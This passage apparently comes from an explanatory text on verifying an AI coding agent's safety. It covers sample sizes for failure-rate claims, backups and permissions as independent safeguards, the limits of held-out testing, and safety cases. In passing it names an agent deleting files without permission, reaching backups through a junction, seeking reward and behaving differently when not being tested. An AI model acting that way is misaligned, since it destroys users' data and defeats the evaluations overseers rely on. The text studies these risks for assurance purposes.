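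For the second claim, running fewer episodes at each of slightly more companies greatly reduces the total. Testing 59 companies with 1,000 episodes each would support the claim but takes 59,000 episodes. Testing 62 companies with 300 episodes each also supports it and takes 18,600. The three extra companies are needed because a company with a failure rate just above 1% has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 episodes. Up to 5% of companies could still have failure rates above 1%, so the developer should also search for dangerous settings, such as junctions, and report those results separately.

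For the third claim, even three million simulated episodes would not test the shift from harmless to dangerous situations. It is more practical to change the system so that the claim depends less on the agent. Suppose tests show that the agent deletes files without permission in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes, and that restoring a backup fails in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, data are lost in at most one in a million episodes. Supporting the backup figure would take about 3,000 trial restorations, all successful.

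The calculation fails if the agent can delete the backups too, for instance through a junction that leads to the backup disk. The developer therefore has to deny the agent access to the backups, which people can check directly in the system's permissions. Backups also can't undo a sent email or a completed payment. The developer could require a person's approval for such actions, but then the agent would no longer be working unsupervised, and the claim would have to change.

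### Whether testing can be enough

The optimistic view is that enough varied shifts justify confidence by themselves. Each new family of shifts that an agent handles leaves fewer plausible proxies, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' training improved behavior on most of 53 evaluations. This view is reasonable for the first two claims about the coding agent, where the tolerated failures are fairly common and the developer can sample from the conditions the claim covers.

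Evidence from held-out shifts is much weaker if the agent may be seeking reward, since ordinary shifts can't expose that however many the developer tests. Critics therefore want tests combined with evidence about how the developer trained the system or how it works internally. The parity example from Wu and colleagues supports this view, since a few tests were enough to determine the system's behavior only because the evaluator already knew what kind of rule it followed. However, this kind of evidence is still limited for neural networks. For example, Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal of evaluation awareness, but it was too unreliable to show whether a model had recognized a particular test.

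Others argue that only staged release can supply the rest of the evidence, and the case of OpenAI's long-running model supports them. But staged release relies on people being able to undo the agent's mistakes, so it can't justify the first irreversible action.

A developer can use all of this evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. For the coding agent, the smaller claims might be that it stays within its operating domain, that the tested companies represent the customers, that the scorer detects every kind of deletion, that the agent behaves the same when it isn't being tested, and that people can restore lost files. A clean record on one new code base would be part of the evidence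 that the tested companies represent the customers, but wouldn't support the other claims.

Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to see, but it doesn't make the writers look for them. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer should therefore ask people with no stake in the release to look for flaws in the argument, and let them choose some of the held-out shifts.
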